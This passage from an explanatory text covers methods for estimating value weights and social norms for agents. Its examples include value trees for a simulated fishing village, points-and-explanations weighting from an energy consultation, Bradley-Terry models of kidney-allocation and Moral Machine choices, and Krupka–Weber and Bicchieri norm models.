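Nobody can answer a swing question about universalism, because universalism has no obvious worst and best level. The modeller first has to break it down into things that an action can affect. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum do this in *Simulations with Values*, using value trees for a simulated fishing village. A tree has one of Schwartz's values at its root, more concrete values on its branches and actions at its leaves.

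The trees for donations are the simplest. Universalism leads to donating to the village council through equality, and tradition leads to it through the wish to sustain the village. Power leads to keeping the money through wealth, and self-direction does so through independence. In the trees for jobs, being mayor can satisfy tradition, power or self-direction, while factory work satisfies only tradition.

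Villagers can also share an abstract value but differ in what it means to them in practice. Heidari and colleagues imagine two people who care about the environment. One buys an electric car, while the other thinks the batteries do more harm than petrol and takes public transport. Their beliefs differ, so a questionnaire on values would miss the difference. Heidari and colleagues know of no standard way to make Schwartz's values concrete, and say that researchers have so far done it according to their own taste.

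Each value in the village has an importance from 0 to 100, and concrete values have the same importance as their root. The importance represents how often a villager needs to satisfy the value. Heidari and colleagues model each value as a water tank that loses 5 units at every time step. A villager attends to the value whose tank is the largest percentage below its target, and considers only actions that serve that value. The villager can then use goals and norms to choose between those actions. Important values have higher targets, and their tanks also fill more slowly. A job adds 80 units to the tank of a value with an importance of 20, but only 20 units if the importance is 80.

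These numbers are therefore not rates of exchange, and a modeller can't simply use them in a weighted sum. The rule that branches inherit the importance of the root would also distort the sum. If the commuter's safety is split into safety from crashes and safety from crime, and each part inherits the full 0.6, safety totals 1.2 against 0.4 for low cost. Its share of the total weight rises from 60% to 75% only because the modeller added a branch. In a weighted sum, the branches have to divide the root's weight between them. This problem doesn't arise in the village because a villager acts on one value at a time.

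Heidari and colleagues chose the importances themselves rather than taking them from a survey. They ran the village once with power at 80 and universalism at 30, and once with power at 20 and universalism at 70. Tradition and self-direction were at 50 both times. With high universalism, the village almost always had as many fishers as it could employ, since fishing also serves that value. With high power, there were fewer fishers, so the factory had less fish to process. More villagers then worked outside the village, which serves self-direction, than in the factory, which serves tradition. An observer who looked only at their jobs might conclude that they cared more about self-direction than tradition, when the two were equally important to them and there were too few factory jobs.

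Survey data would not fit easily into this model. The model requires the importances of opposite values to add up to between 90 and 110, so a villager with universalism at 70 must have power between 20 and 40. Real respondents often rate opposite values as both important or both unimportant, so the modeller would have to change many people's answers before using them to create villagers.

### Weights from points and written reasons

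Researchers can also connect values to actions by asking people to explain their preferences. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Of its 1,376 participants, 876 explained why they had given points to at least one policy, writing 3,229 explanations in total. Four annotators marked the values they found in the texts and agreed on a list of 18. Siebert and colleagues kept the five with at least 250 mentions.

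They then drew up a table of ones and zeros that links the values to the policies. A value gets a 1 for a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy mention it. To estimate what matters to a participant, they multiply her points for each policy by the ones and zeros in a value's row and add up the results. For a participant who gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, the calculation looks like this:

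| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Supplying the country | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
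| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Nature and landscape, for example, gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it ranks the participant's values but does not weight them.

A single cell can change the ranking. The table published in 2022 also had a 1 for cooperation under the few large sites, although only 17 explanations mentioned it there. With that 1, cooperation scores 100 and ties for first place. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, has a 0 in that cell.

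The ones and zeros also discard a lot of information. Explanations of the policy in which the municipality leads mention leadership 349 times and self-determination 35 times, yet both values get a 1. Every value has a 1 for the two most popular policies, which received 51 of the 100 points on average, so about half of all points add the same amount to every value without affecting their order. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every policy, so it comes first or joint first for every participant, however she divides her points.

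Siebert and colleagues correct the table for each participant using her explanations of her choices. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that a person who values something treats it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a participant explains her choice of a policy by one value and doesn't mention others that rank above it, the method sets those others to 0 for that policy.

Suppose the participant's only written explanation is that residents should control their own energy supply. Self-determination keeps its 70 points, but the other four values each lose the 40 points she gave to the policy in which residents do it themselves. Their scores fall to 60, 50, 40 and 40, so self-determination moves from last place to first.

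Another rule compares explanations of different policies. If she supports one policy because of leadership and a second because of self-determination, leadership loses its 1 for the second policy and self-determination loses its 1 for the first. Explanations also break ties. Leadership and cooperation both have 80 in the table, so if she mentions cooperation in any explanation and never mentions leadership, cooperation takes third place.

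One objection is that people often invent reasons after they have decided. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition more than from reasoning. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a good answer when the goal is to advise a municipality, since residents should be able to recognise their own reasons in the advice. It is less convincing for a simulation that has to predict what residents will do.

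To evaluate the methods, Siebert and colleagues asked two people familiar with the consultation to read participants' points and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each participant. They made 1,047 judgements, of which 766 remained after "I do not know" answers were removed. In 269 cases, both evaluators had judged the same pair of values for the same participant, and they agreed in only 122 (45%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

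When the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 3.31 times as well as the points alone. The extended version lowers this figure to 2.64. The explanations alone did about as well as the full method.

This shows that the explanations contain information missing from the table, but not that the rankings are correct. The evaluators had read the same explanations, which favours any method that relies on them, and nobody asked the participants whether they agreed with the result. The rankings also depend heavily on the method. Leadership comes joint last on average when Liscio and colleagues use only the points, and first when they use only the explanations.

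Liscio and colleagues suggest that a program could go back to participants whose points and words conflict. They trained a language model to recognise the five values in the explanations, and simulated checking the model's interpretations with participants, starting with those who had the largest conflicts. This improved the estimates no faster than choosing participants at random.

The consultation also limits what the weights can mean. According to TU Delft, whose researchers ran it, the six policies were ideas designed to provoke reactions rather than concrete plans. A resident who worried about the landscape could not know how many wind turbines a policy would bring, so her points depend on a range she had to imagine.

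Fairness is missing from the five values, even though it was one of the main concerns participants wrote about. It came up much less when they explained why they gave points to a policy, and the method uses only those explanations. An agent with these weights would ignore one of the participants' main objections.

Self-determination may rank too high for the municipality as a whole, because residents who volunteered to take part gave more points to the policy in which residents do it themselves than randomly sampled residents did.

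### Countries as single agents

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use three questions from the European Values Study to construct value systems for 34 countries, treating each country as one agent with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. The share of people who call religion important in their lives becomes the weight on religiosity, and the remainder becomes the weight on permissiveness. Germany gets 0.36 for religiosity and 0.64 for permissiveness, while Georgia gets 0.94 and 0.06.

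Like the Swiss figure of 0.32, these weights measure how many people hold a value, not how strongly they hold it, so they are not rates of exchange between values. The weight on permissiveness has even less support, because the question doesn't mention permissiveness. For example, a woman who prays every day and thinks her neighbours' divorces are their own business counts entirely towards religiosity.

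The promotion scores come from questions about whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The second question is partly about a belief, since people can disagree about how children fare without disagreeing about what matters. Lera-Leri and colleagues use religious people's answers as the scores for religiosity and non-religious people's answers as the scores for permissiveness, on a scale from −1 to 1. The survey doesn't ask about refraining from these actions, so they assume that the score for refraining from an action is the negative of the score for doing it.

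| | Weight on religiosity | Weight on permissiveness | Divorce, score on religiosity | Divorce, score on permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.50 | −0.32 |

The numbers make sense only as opinions about divorce, which non-religious Georgians tend to disapprove of and religious Germans tend to accept. These opinions don't show how far a divorce serves permissiveness or religiosity. Read literally, the numbers would mean that divorce works against permissiveness in Georgia and serves religiosity in Germany.

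Lera-Leri and colleagues use these value systems to demonstrate a way of computing a consensus and don't calculate utilities from them. They write that they are "far from aiming at providing realistic insights about European values" and want only to illustrate their approach with a simplified example. They repeat the caution in their 2024 study, which uses the same survey data.

A modeller who ignored the caution and put the numbers into a weighted sum would get 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.59 = 0.47 for divorce in Germany and −0.49 in Georgia. If the scores are the average answers of religious and non-religious people, each total is just the country's average opinion of divorce, which the modeller could have taken directly from the survey without using values.

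## Estimating weights from choices

Researchers can show people a set of options and estimate the weights that best explain their choices. Unlike importance ratings, these weights show how much of one thing a person would give up for more of another. For example, if a commuter repeatedly chooses between journeys that differ in safety and cost, researchers can estimate how much more she would pay for a safer journey.

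### Choices with some randomness

The same person may take the car on one occasion and the bus on another, even if nothing relevant has changed. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random amount to the utility of each option:

U(a) = V(a) + e(a)

V(a) is the weighted sum, and e(a) is a random term that covers mood, inattention and anything else the researcher has not measured. The person picks the option with the higher V(a) + e(a). If V is much higher for one option, the random term rarely changes the choice, but if V is equal for both, the person picks each half the time.

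To turn this into a probability, researchers have to assume a shape for the noise. A normal distribution, the usual bell curve, gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. A Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives the logit model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A is then simply V(A) − V(B).

The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula written for pairs. Each option has a positive strength p, and P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If people choose A over B 75% of the time, A is three times as strong as B, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The strength is the exponential of the utility, so a ratio of 3 to 1 means a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. The model also predicts choices between options that nobody has compared. If B is twice as strong as C, A is six times as strong as C, and people should choose A over C 86% of the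 time.

Weights can be estimated the same way. Suppose the commuter chooses many times between a car that is 0.2 safer and a bus that scores 0.6 higher on low cost, and takes the bus 77% of the time. The log odds are about 1.2, so 0.6 × w(cost) − 0.2 × w(safety) = 1.2. When the car is 0.5 safer instead, she takes it 65% of the time, so 0.5 × w(safety) − 0.6 × w(cost) = 0.6. Solving the two equations gives a weight of 6 for safety and 4 for cost, or 0.6 and 0.4 after dividing by their sum. With more comparisons than weights, there is usually no exact solution, so a program searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

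### Caring less or answering less consistently

A colleague faces the same two choices. He takes the bus 65% of the time in the first and the car 57% of the time in the second. Solving the equations gives weights of 3 and 2, each half the commuter's, so the ratio is the same. He may care half as much about both things, or he may care just as much and choose twice as erratically.

We can't tell from a respondent's choices whether he cares little about the options or answers inconsistently, because doubling every utility and the noise together would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The logit model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so people who answer less consistently get smaller weights and seem to care less. A tired respondent who clicks at random gets weights near zero, as if nothing mattered to him.

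Noisier answers shrink all the estimated weights by the same factor. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the option with the highest total for one person, since its choice depends only on the ratios of the weights. It is a problem when researchers compare the size of weights between groups. If older respondents struggle to read the screen, they will seem to care less about everything. Disagreement between people also shrinks the weights when researchers pool their answers, because the model treats it as noise.

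### Who gets the kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's choices to break such ties.

They first asked 100 people which features of patients a policy for allocating kidneys should consider and which it should ignore. People most often said to consider age (80 mentions, against 10 for ignoring it), although the question had given age as an example. Health problems that people can control, such as those due to drinking, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9).

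Freedman and colleagues turned these into three contrasts. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people, recruited online, each went through all 28 pairs and chose which patient should get a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in all.

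The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model twice, once with a separate score for each kind of patient and once with scores built up from the three attributes:

| Patient | Separate score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
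| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In the published table, three pairs of neighbouring figures in the last column appear to be swapped. As printed, they would make cancer count for more than heavy drinking, although respondents favoured cancer patients over heavy drinkers. The table above shows them swapped back.

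In the last column, cancer multiplies a patient's score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. The logarithms of these factors, −1.2, −2.0 and −2.4, are the weights in a weighted sum, so being 70 counts about twice as much as cancer. Like swing weights, these weights apply only to the contrasts respondents saw.

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the separate scores. It then searches among the solutions with that many transplants for the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never reduces the number of transplants to favour a higher-scoring patient, because respondents had not compared different numbers of patients.

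In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of pairs, with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the most preferred kind got a match nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the change affected pairs who are hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood type O, since other pairs usually find a match anyway.

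The sizes of the scores are hard to justify. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. If two patients were identical except that one would live a month longer, nearly everyone might choose her, and the logit model would give her a much higher score for a trivial advantage. The model assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, but people make few mistakes when the options differ in one obvious way.

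Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own scores. When they tried evenly spaced scores instead, from 1 for the top kind of patient to 0.993 for the bottom, the matches hardly changed. The two sets of scores can still rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind, while another saves two of the second-ranked kind. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores, by 1.003 to 0.472, and the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations, so the ranking of the kinds of patient was nearly all that mattered. An algorithm that traded the number of transplants against the kind of patient would depend much more on the sizes of the scores.

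### The Moral Machine

The best-known data of this kind come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes failed. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the site collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people. The scenarios drew on twenty characters, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor and a dog, who might be passengers or pedestrians crossing on a green or red light.

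Noothigattu and colleagues published the first study of the data. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person, with utility as a weighted sum of the features of each outcome. They then merged the models into one that could choose for a car in a split second. The average person had answered 14 questions, which is very few for estimating weights on twenty characters.

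Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues deal with this in two ways in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). They replace the characters with 18 more abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, so an answer about one old character also provides information about other old characters. They also use a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, such as their country. If a respondent has seen only one scenario with a doctor, the model estimates her weight on doctors mainly from other group members' answers. The model also learns which weights tend to go together, so a high weight on infants can raise the estimate for pregnant women.

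To test the model, Kim and colleagues used each person's first eight answers to predict the next five. Predictions kept improving as they increased the group from 4 people to 128, but not in a version that treated each person separately. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer when the model put the probability of swerving near 50%, which suggests that it had identified the choices people found hard.

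Borrowing from the group can misrepresent people with unusual priorities. If someone who cares little about age has answered few questions, the model pulls her estimated weight on age towards the average. An agent acting on her behalf would then partly follow her compatriots' priorities. This matters less in a simulation of the whole country.

Both models assume that people add up the worth of the characters on each side. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested this assumption on 15,226,477 choices between groups of pedestrians. Their best weighted sum had 22 parameters and included penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted choices better than a neural network when both learned from small samples, but the neural network did better with enough data. People's choices must therefore contain regular patterns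 that the weighted sum missed.

Agrawal and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding principles that apply when the two groups differ in a particular way, such as in age or sex. A weighted sum gives a girl the same value whoever is in the other group, but respondents apparently reacted to the contrast between the groups. An additive model is therefore a good first approximation for such data, and probably the best choice for a survey of a few hundred people.

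The data also have faults. In one dilemma that Agrawal and colleagues examined, over 99% of 649 recorded answers saved a dog and three cats rather than four people. They suggest that such outliers may be noise, but ordinary inconsistency could hardly produce so lopsided a result, and something may have gone wrong when those answers were collected. *ConjointNet* (2025) adds that the website did not fully randomise its scenarios, although the standard analysis requires full randomisation.

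*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to the data for each of 137 countries and treats the countries as voters. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 scenarios and measures how far their choices are from the human average on nine factors, including age and social status.

Such comparisons rely on average effects on the probability of being spared. For example, the 0.49 for age means respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger characters than the older ones. An average effect depends on which other differences appeared in the scenarios, so it is not a weight in a utility function. If the scenarios had paired large groups with small ones more often, respondents would have based more of their choices on the number of lives, and the effect of age could have been smaller.

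### Asking the same question again

Nearly all these studies ask each question once, so their results can't distinguish a settled view from a passing one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly relatives who depended on them, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. That study covers the 52 of the 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers.

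For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked their more frequent choice. On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, stability was above 99%. On three controversial pairs it was 86% to 88%, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. Only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

The measure slightly overstates people's consistency. The six pairs appeared twice per session, and someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. Most respondents were far more consistent than that, even on a pair that divided the group 53% to 47%. On that pair, one patient would gain ten more years of life, while the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. A pooled model would treat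 the near-even split as indifference, although most individuals had a clear preference.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On that same pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used the resulting weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. As a random utility model predicts, people switched more often when the patients were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between distance and stability).

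Boerstler and colleagues then asked whether the weights themselves change. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. This comparison understates how much people agree with themselves, because the single-session models were fitted to at most 60 answers each, while the models of different people used all their sessions.

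Simulated respondents who followed fixed rules without mistakes reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from having too few answers. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the remaining nine points to people changing how they decide, but random slips would have a similar effect even if a person's weights never changed. A better baseline would be simulated people with fixed weights who are as inconsistent as real respondents.

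Close calls reveal the most about the weights an agent needs, but they also get the least stable answers. Easy questions get stable answers that reveal little, since almost any weights would predict them. Some methods save time by having a program choose each new question by estimating how informative the answer will be. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the success of these methods depends on the assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary.

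Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days when the stakes are high. Repetition would also show which choices a person finds close, so an agent could refer those back to her instead of deciding. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the respondents had no stake in the outcome. Answers from doctors or kidney patients might be either more stable or less stable.

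### What a pair of options leaves out

A choice between two patients doesn't show how a person made it. One respondent may weigh age against drinking, while another always picks the younger patient and considers drinking only if the ages are equal. If the survey includes only large age differences, both may give the same answers and receive the same weights. Their answers could differ for patients aged 41 and 42, because the first respondent might choose based on drinking while the second would still pick the younger patient.

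For this reason, some researchers talk to people while they choose. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers explained how dialysis works, showed each participant three pairs of patients and discussed how the participant chose between the patients in each pair. In a conversation, people can mention a rule, admit that they are unsure or ask for facts not on the screen. The written reasons in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation provided some of the same information from hundreds of people at once.

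Researchers also decide which attributes people see. Freedman and colleagues left this partly to the public, and most of the people they asked did not consider race an acceptable attribute. Excluding it keeps open discrimination out of the weights, but Freedman and colleagues warn that subtler biases may remain. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related criticism of Kim and colleagues' model, arguing that omitting race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. Modellers may need an attribute to predict behaviour even if they should exclude it from a model meant to guide decisions.

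### Learning from comparisons and from behaviour

All of these models take the features of the options as given. Pedestrians are easy to count, but the professionalism of a firefighter's actions is much harder to measure. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore learn the promotion scores first and then the weights. They also deal with whole sequences of actions, such as a route through a city, instead of single choices.

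In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to maximise its total reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning first estimates the rewards by comparing pairs of action sequences. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is close to optimal and looks for rewards that would make it so.

In the first stage, an expert compares pairs of routes on one value at a time, such as sustainability. The expert rates how much better one route serves that value on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means both serve it equally well. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these ratings through the Bradley-Terry formula. A rating of 0.75 again means a score difference of 1.1, but here 0.75 measures how much better one route is, not how often people choose it. The method can therefore learn the size of the differences without relying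 on people's choices being inconsistent.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the judgements are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the learned scores for those routes differ from the true ones only by a constant, so the same routes win. But few experts could be that exact, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each route and converting the ratings. The result then depends on the rating scale. Ratings of 4 and 3 become a judgement of 0.73, while the same answers coded as 8 and 6 become 0.88.

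The second stage estimates a particular agent's weights from its behaviour. The algorithm starts with a guess and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these counts with the observed agent's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. The promotion scores would be hard to estimate from behaviour alone, because someone who always takes the best of three routes never reveals which of the other two is better.

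Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism, which includes using proper equipment, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. After 10,000 comparisons, the learned scores ranked sequences of actions as the true scores did about 99% of the time. The second stage recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating, for example, 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

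The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and drivers who valued sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned scores were almost perfect, and drivers with the learned weights chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties. Yet some of the weights were wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
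| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

Roads that save time tend to save fuel as well, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort behaves much like one who also cares a little about fuel. No algorithm could separate the two from their routes alone. A modeller who only wants to reproduce traffic on these roads can ignore the difference. It would matter if the city's drivers switched to electric cars, because the fastest roads might no longer use the least energy, and the two kinds of driver would then choose differently. Kidney surveys avoid this problem because researchers can invent patients whose age and drinking vary independently.

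Both tests also gave the method favourable conditions. The researchers had programmed the simulated agents to choose by a weighted sum, and the algorithm received their complete decision rules instead of a limited sample of trips. Human drivers also act on habits, errands and mistaken beliefs about traffic, but the method assumes these matter only when two routes tie on values. If a woman takes a slow road every morning to drop her child at school, the algorithm would underestimate the weight she gives to efficiency.

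## Encoding social norms

The weighted sum still leaves out the rule at the commuter's office that the few parking spaces are for colleagues with children to drop off. Before adding it, a modeller has to find out both what people in the group usually do, which is called a descriptive norm, and what they think one ought to do, which is called an injunctive norm. The two often agree, but bribery, for example, can be common in a country where nearly everyone condemns it.

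Most questions in value surveys record the respondent's own opinion, which is different from either kind of norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a person's own view of what people ought to do from her belief about what others think she ought to do, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour. In one survey, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A modeller who relied on the landlords' own opinions would conclude that nobody objects, but landlords who followed what they believed was the norm might still turn couples away. A survey of norms therefore has to ask respondents about other people.

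Modellers have at least four ways to put a norm into an agent:

| Encoding | The parking rule in the model |
|---|---|
| Utility term | Taking a space lowers the car's total by some amount |
| Hard limit | Commuters without children cannot choose the car |
| Threshold | A commuter follows the rule once she has seen enough colleagues follow it |
| Probability | A commuter without children takes a space on 5% of days |

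### Paying people to identify the norm

Economists most often start by representing a norm as a term in the utility function, and the theory of planned behaviour in psychology also treats social pressure as one influence among several. Finding numbers for this term is difficult. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* measured an injunctive norm and then estimated how much money people would give up to follow it.

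They used the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) decides how to divide money with an anonymous partner who has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the partner with nothing. In a second version, the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, so a dictator who cares only about the final amounts should choose the same division in both.

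Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to read about one of the two versions and rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Respondents earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. This gave them a reason to report what they expected others to say, instead of their own view or an answer that made them sound virtuous.

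The researchers scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The mean score for an action is its appropriateness, N(a):

| Final division (dictator, partner) | N(a), standard game | N(a), bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Respondents rated an even split as the most appropriate action in both games. But they judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it, even when the partner ended up with the same amount.

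The ratings then enter a utility function:

u(a) = V(payoff) + g · N(a)

V is the value of the money the dictator keeps, and g is how much she cares about doing what others consider appropriate. To estimate g, Krupka and Weber had 106 other students play one of the two games for real money. They assumed that every dollar adds the same amount to V and fitted a logit model to the choices. The estimates were 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for g. Moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one raises N(a) by 2, so it is worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or $5.66, to the dictator.

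With these numbers, keeping all $10 in the standard game has a utility of 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07, and an even split has a utility of 4.90. In the bully game, the figures are 4.89 and 5.01, so the even split has the higher utility. The students' choices shifted the same way. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split the money evenly in the standard game and 37% in the bully game.

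The ratings also predicted that dictators who kept more than half would be more likely to keep everything in the bully game than in the standard one. In the bully game, taking any money is already inappropriate, so taking the rest adds less to the offence than it would in the standard game. Of these dictators, 52% left their partner with nothing in the bully game, compared with 40% in the standard one.

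Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for experiments that other researchers had already run. In one, dictators could walk away with $10 without the partner learning about the game. Respondents rated this at −0.07, against −0.80 for playing and keeping everything. Partners received about half as much money when dictators had this option. In another, the dictator had $5 to divide, and some dictators could also take $1 from the partner. When taking was possible, the rating for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26, and dictators gave less. The weights from the first experiment correctly predicted the general direction of both changes. Those weights came from different people in a different game, so this is good evidence that the ratings capture something real.

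The dollar value of the norm is less reliable. It was $5.68 in the experiment with the exit, but only $2.67 in the one with $5 to divide. The weights from the $10 games also predicted too much fairness in the $5 game. People may judge a sacrifice by its share of the money available. If so, a modeller cannot apply a dollar figure from one decision to another. Krupka and Weber expect that much higher stakes would require different weights.

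The mean rating can also hide disagreement. For giving away all $10 in the standard game, 43% of respondents chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate", and the mean rating was 0.18. An action that everyone considered nearly neutral would get a similar mean, although respondents share no norm about giving away the full $10. A modeller should therefore check the spread of the ratings before treating the mean as a norm.

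Krupka and Weber argue that the ratings reflect norms rather than the actions respondents expected dictators to choose. If the ratings reflected expectations, almost everyone would have had to expect an even split, which only a minority of dictators chose. They also cite a study in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they tried to match American students than when they tried to match people from their home country. The method can therefore measure the norms of a particular group, as long as respondents know which group they have to match.

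### Following a norm only if others do

The formula above leaves out what other people do, but on Bicchieri's account people conform to a norm only if they expect others to. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) add in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* that people must also believe that enough others think they ought to conform.

Bicchieri's original utility function subtracts a penalty from a person's own payoff:

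utility = own payoff − k × largest loss the violation causes to anyone else

Here k is the person's sensitivity to the norm. Suppose the norm is to split $10 evenly, and a dictator keeps $8. Her partner gets $2 instead of $5, so her utility is 8 − 3k, compared with 5 for an even split. Each dollar she keeps beyond $5 adds 1 to her utility and subtracts k, so she should split evenly if k is above 1 and keep all $10 if k is below 1. The formula never makes her strictly prefer to give between $1 and $4, but 46% of dictators gave amounts in that range in Krupka and Weber's standard game. To reproduce such choices, a modeller has to add random noise or let each further dollar count for less.

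A later version applies the penalty only if the person believes that everyone else will follow some rule. In simplified form, the penalty becomes k × d × the losses to others, where d is 1 if she believes this and 0 if she does not. The commuter's neighbour has a utility of 0.75 for driving and 0.63 for taking the bus. If the penalty for taking a parking space is 0.2, her utility for driving drops to 0.55 and she takes the bus. If she learns that half the office ignores the rule, d becomes 0, so there is no penalty and she drives.

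An experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, supports the switch. The researchers told some dictators what earlier participants had done, told others what earlier participants thought one should do, and told a third group both. Each kind of information influenced choices when it did not conflict with the other. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what people had done made a difference. A model based only on ratings of appropriateness would keep predicting compliance after most people had stopped complying.

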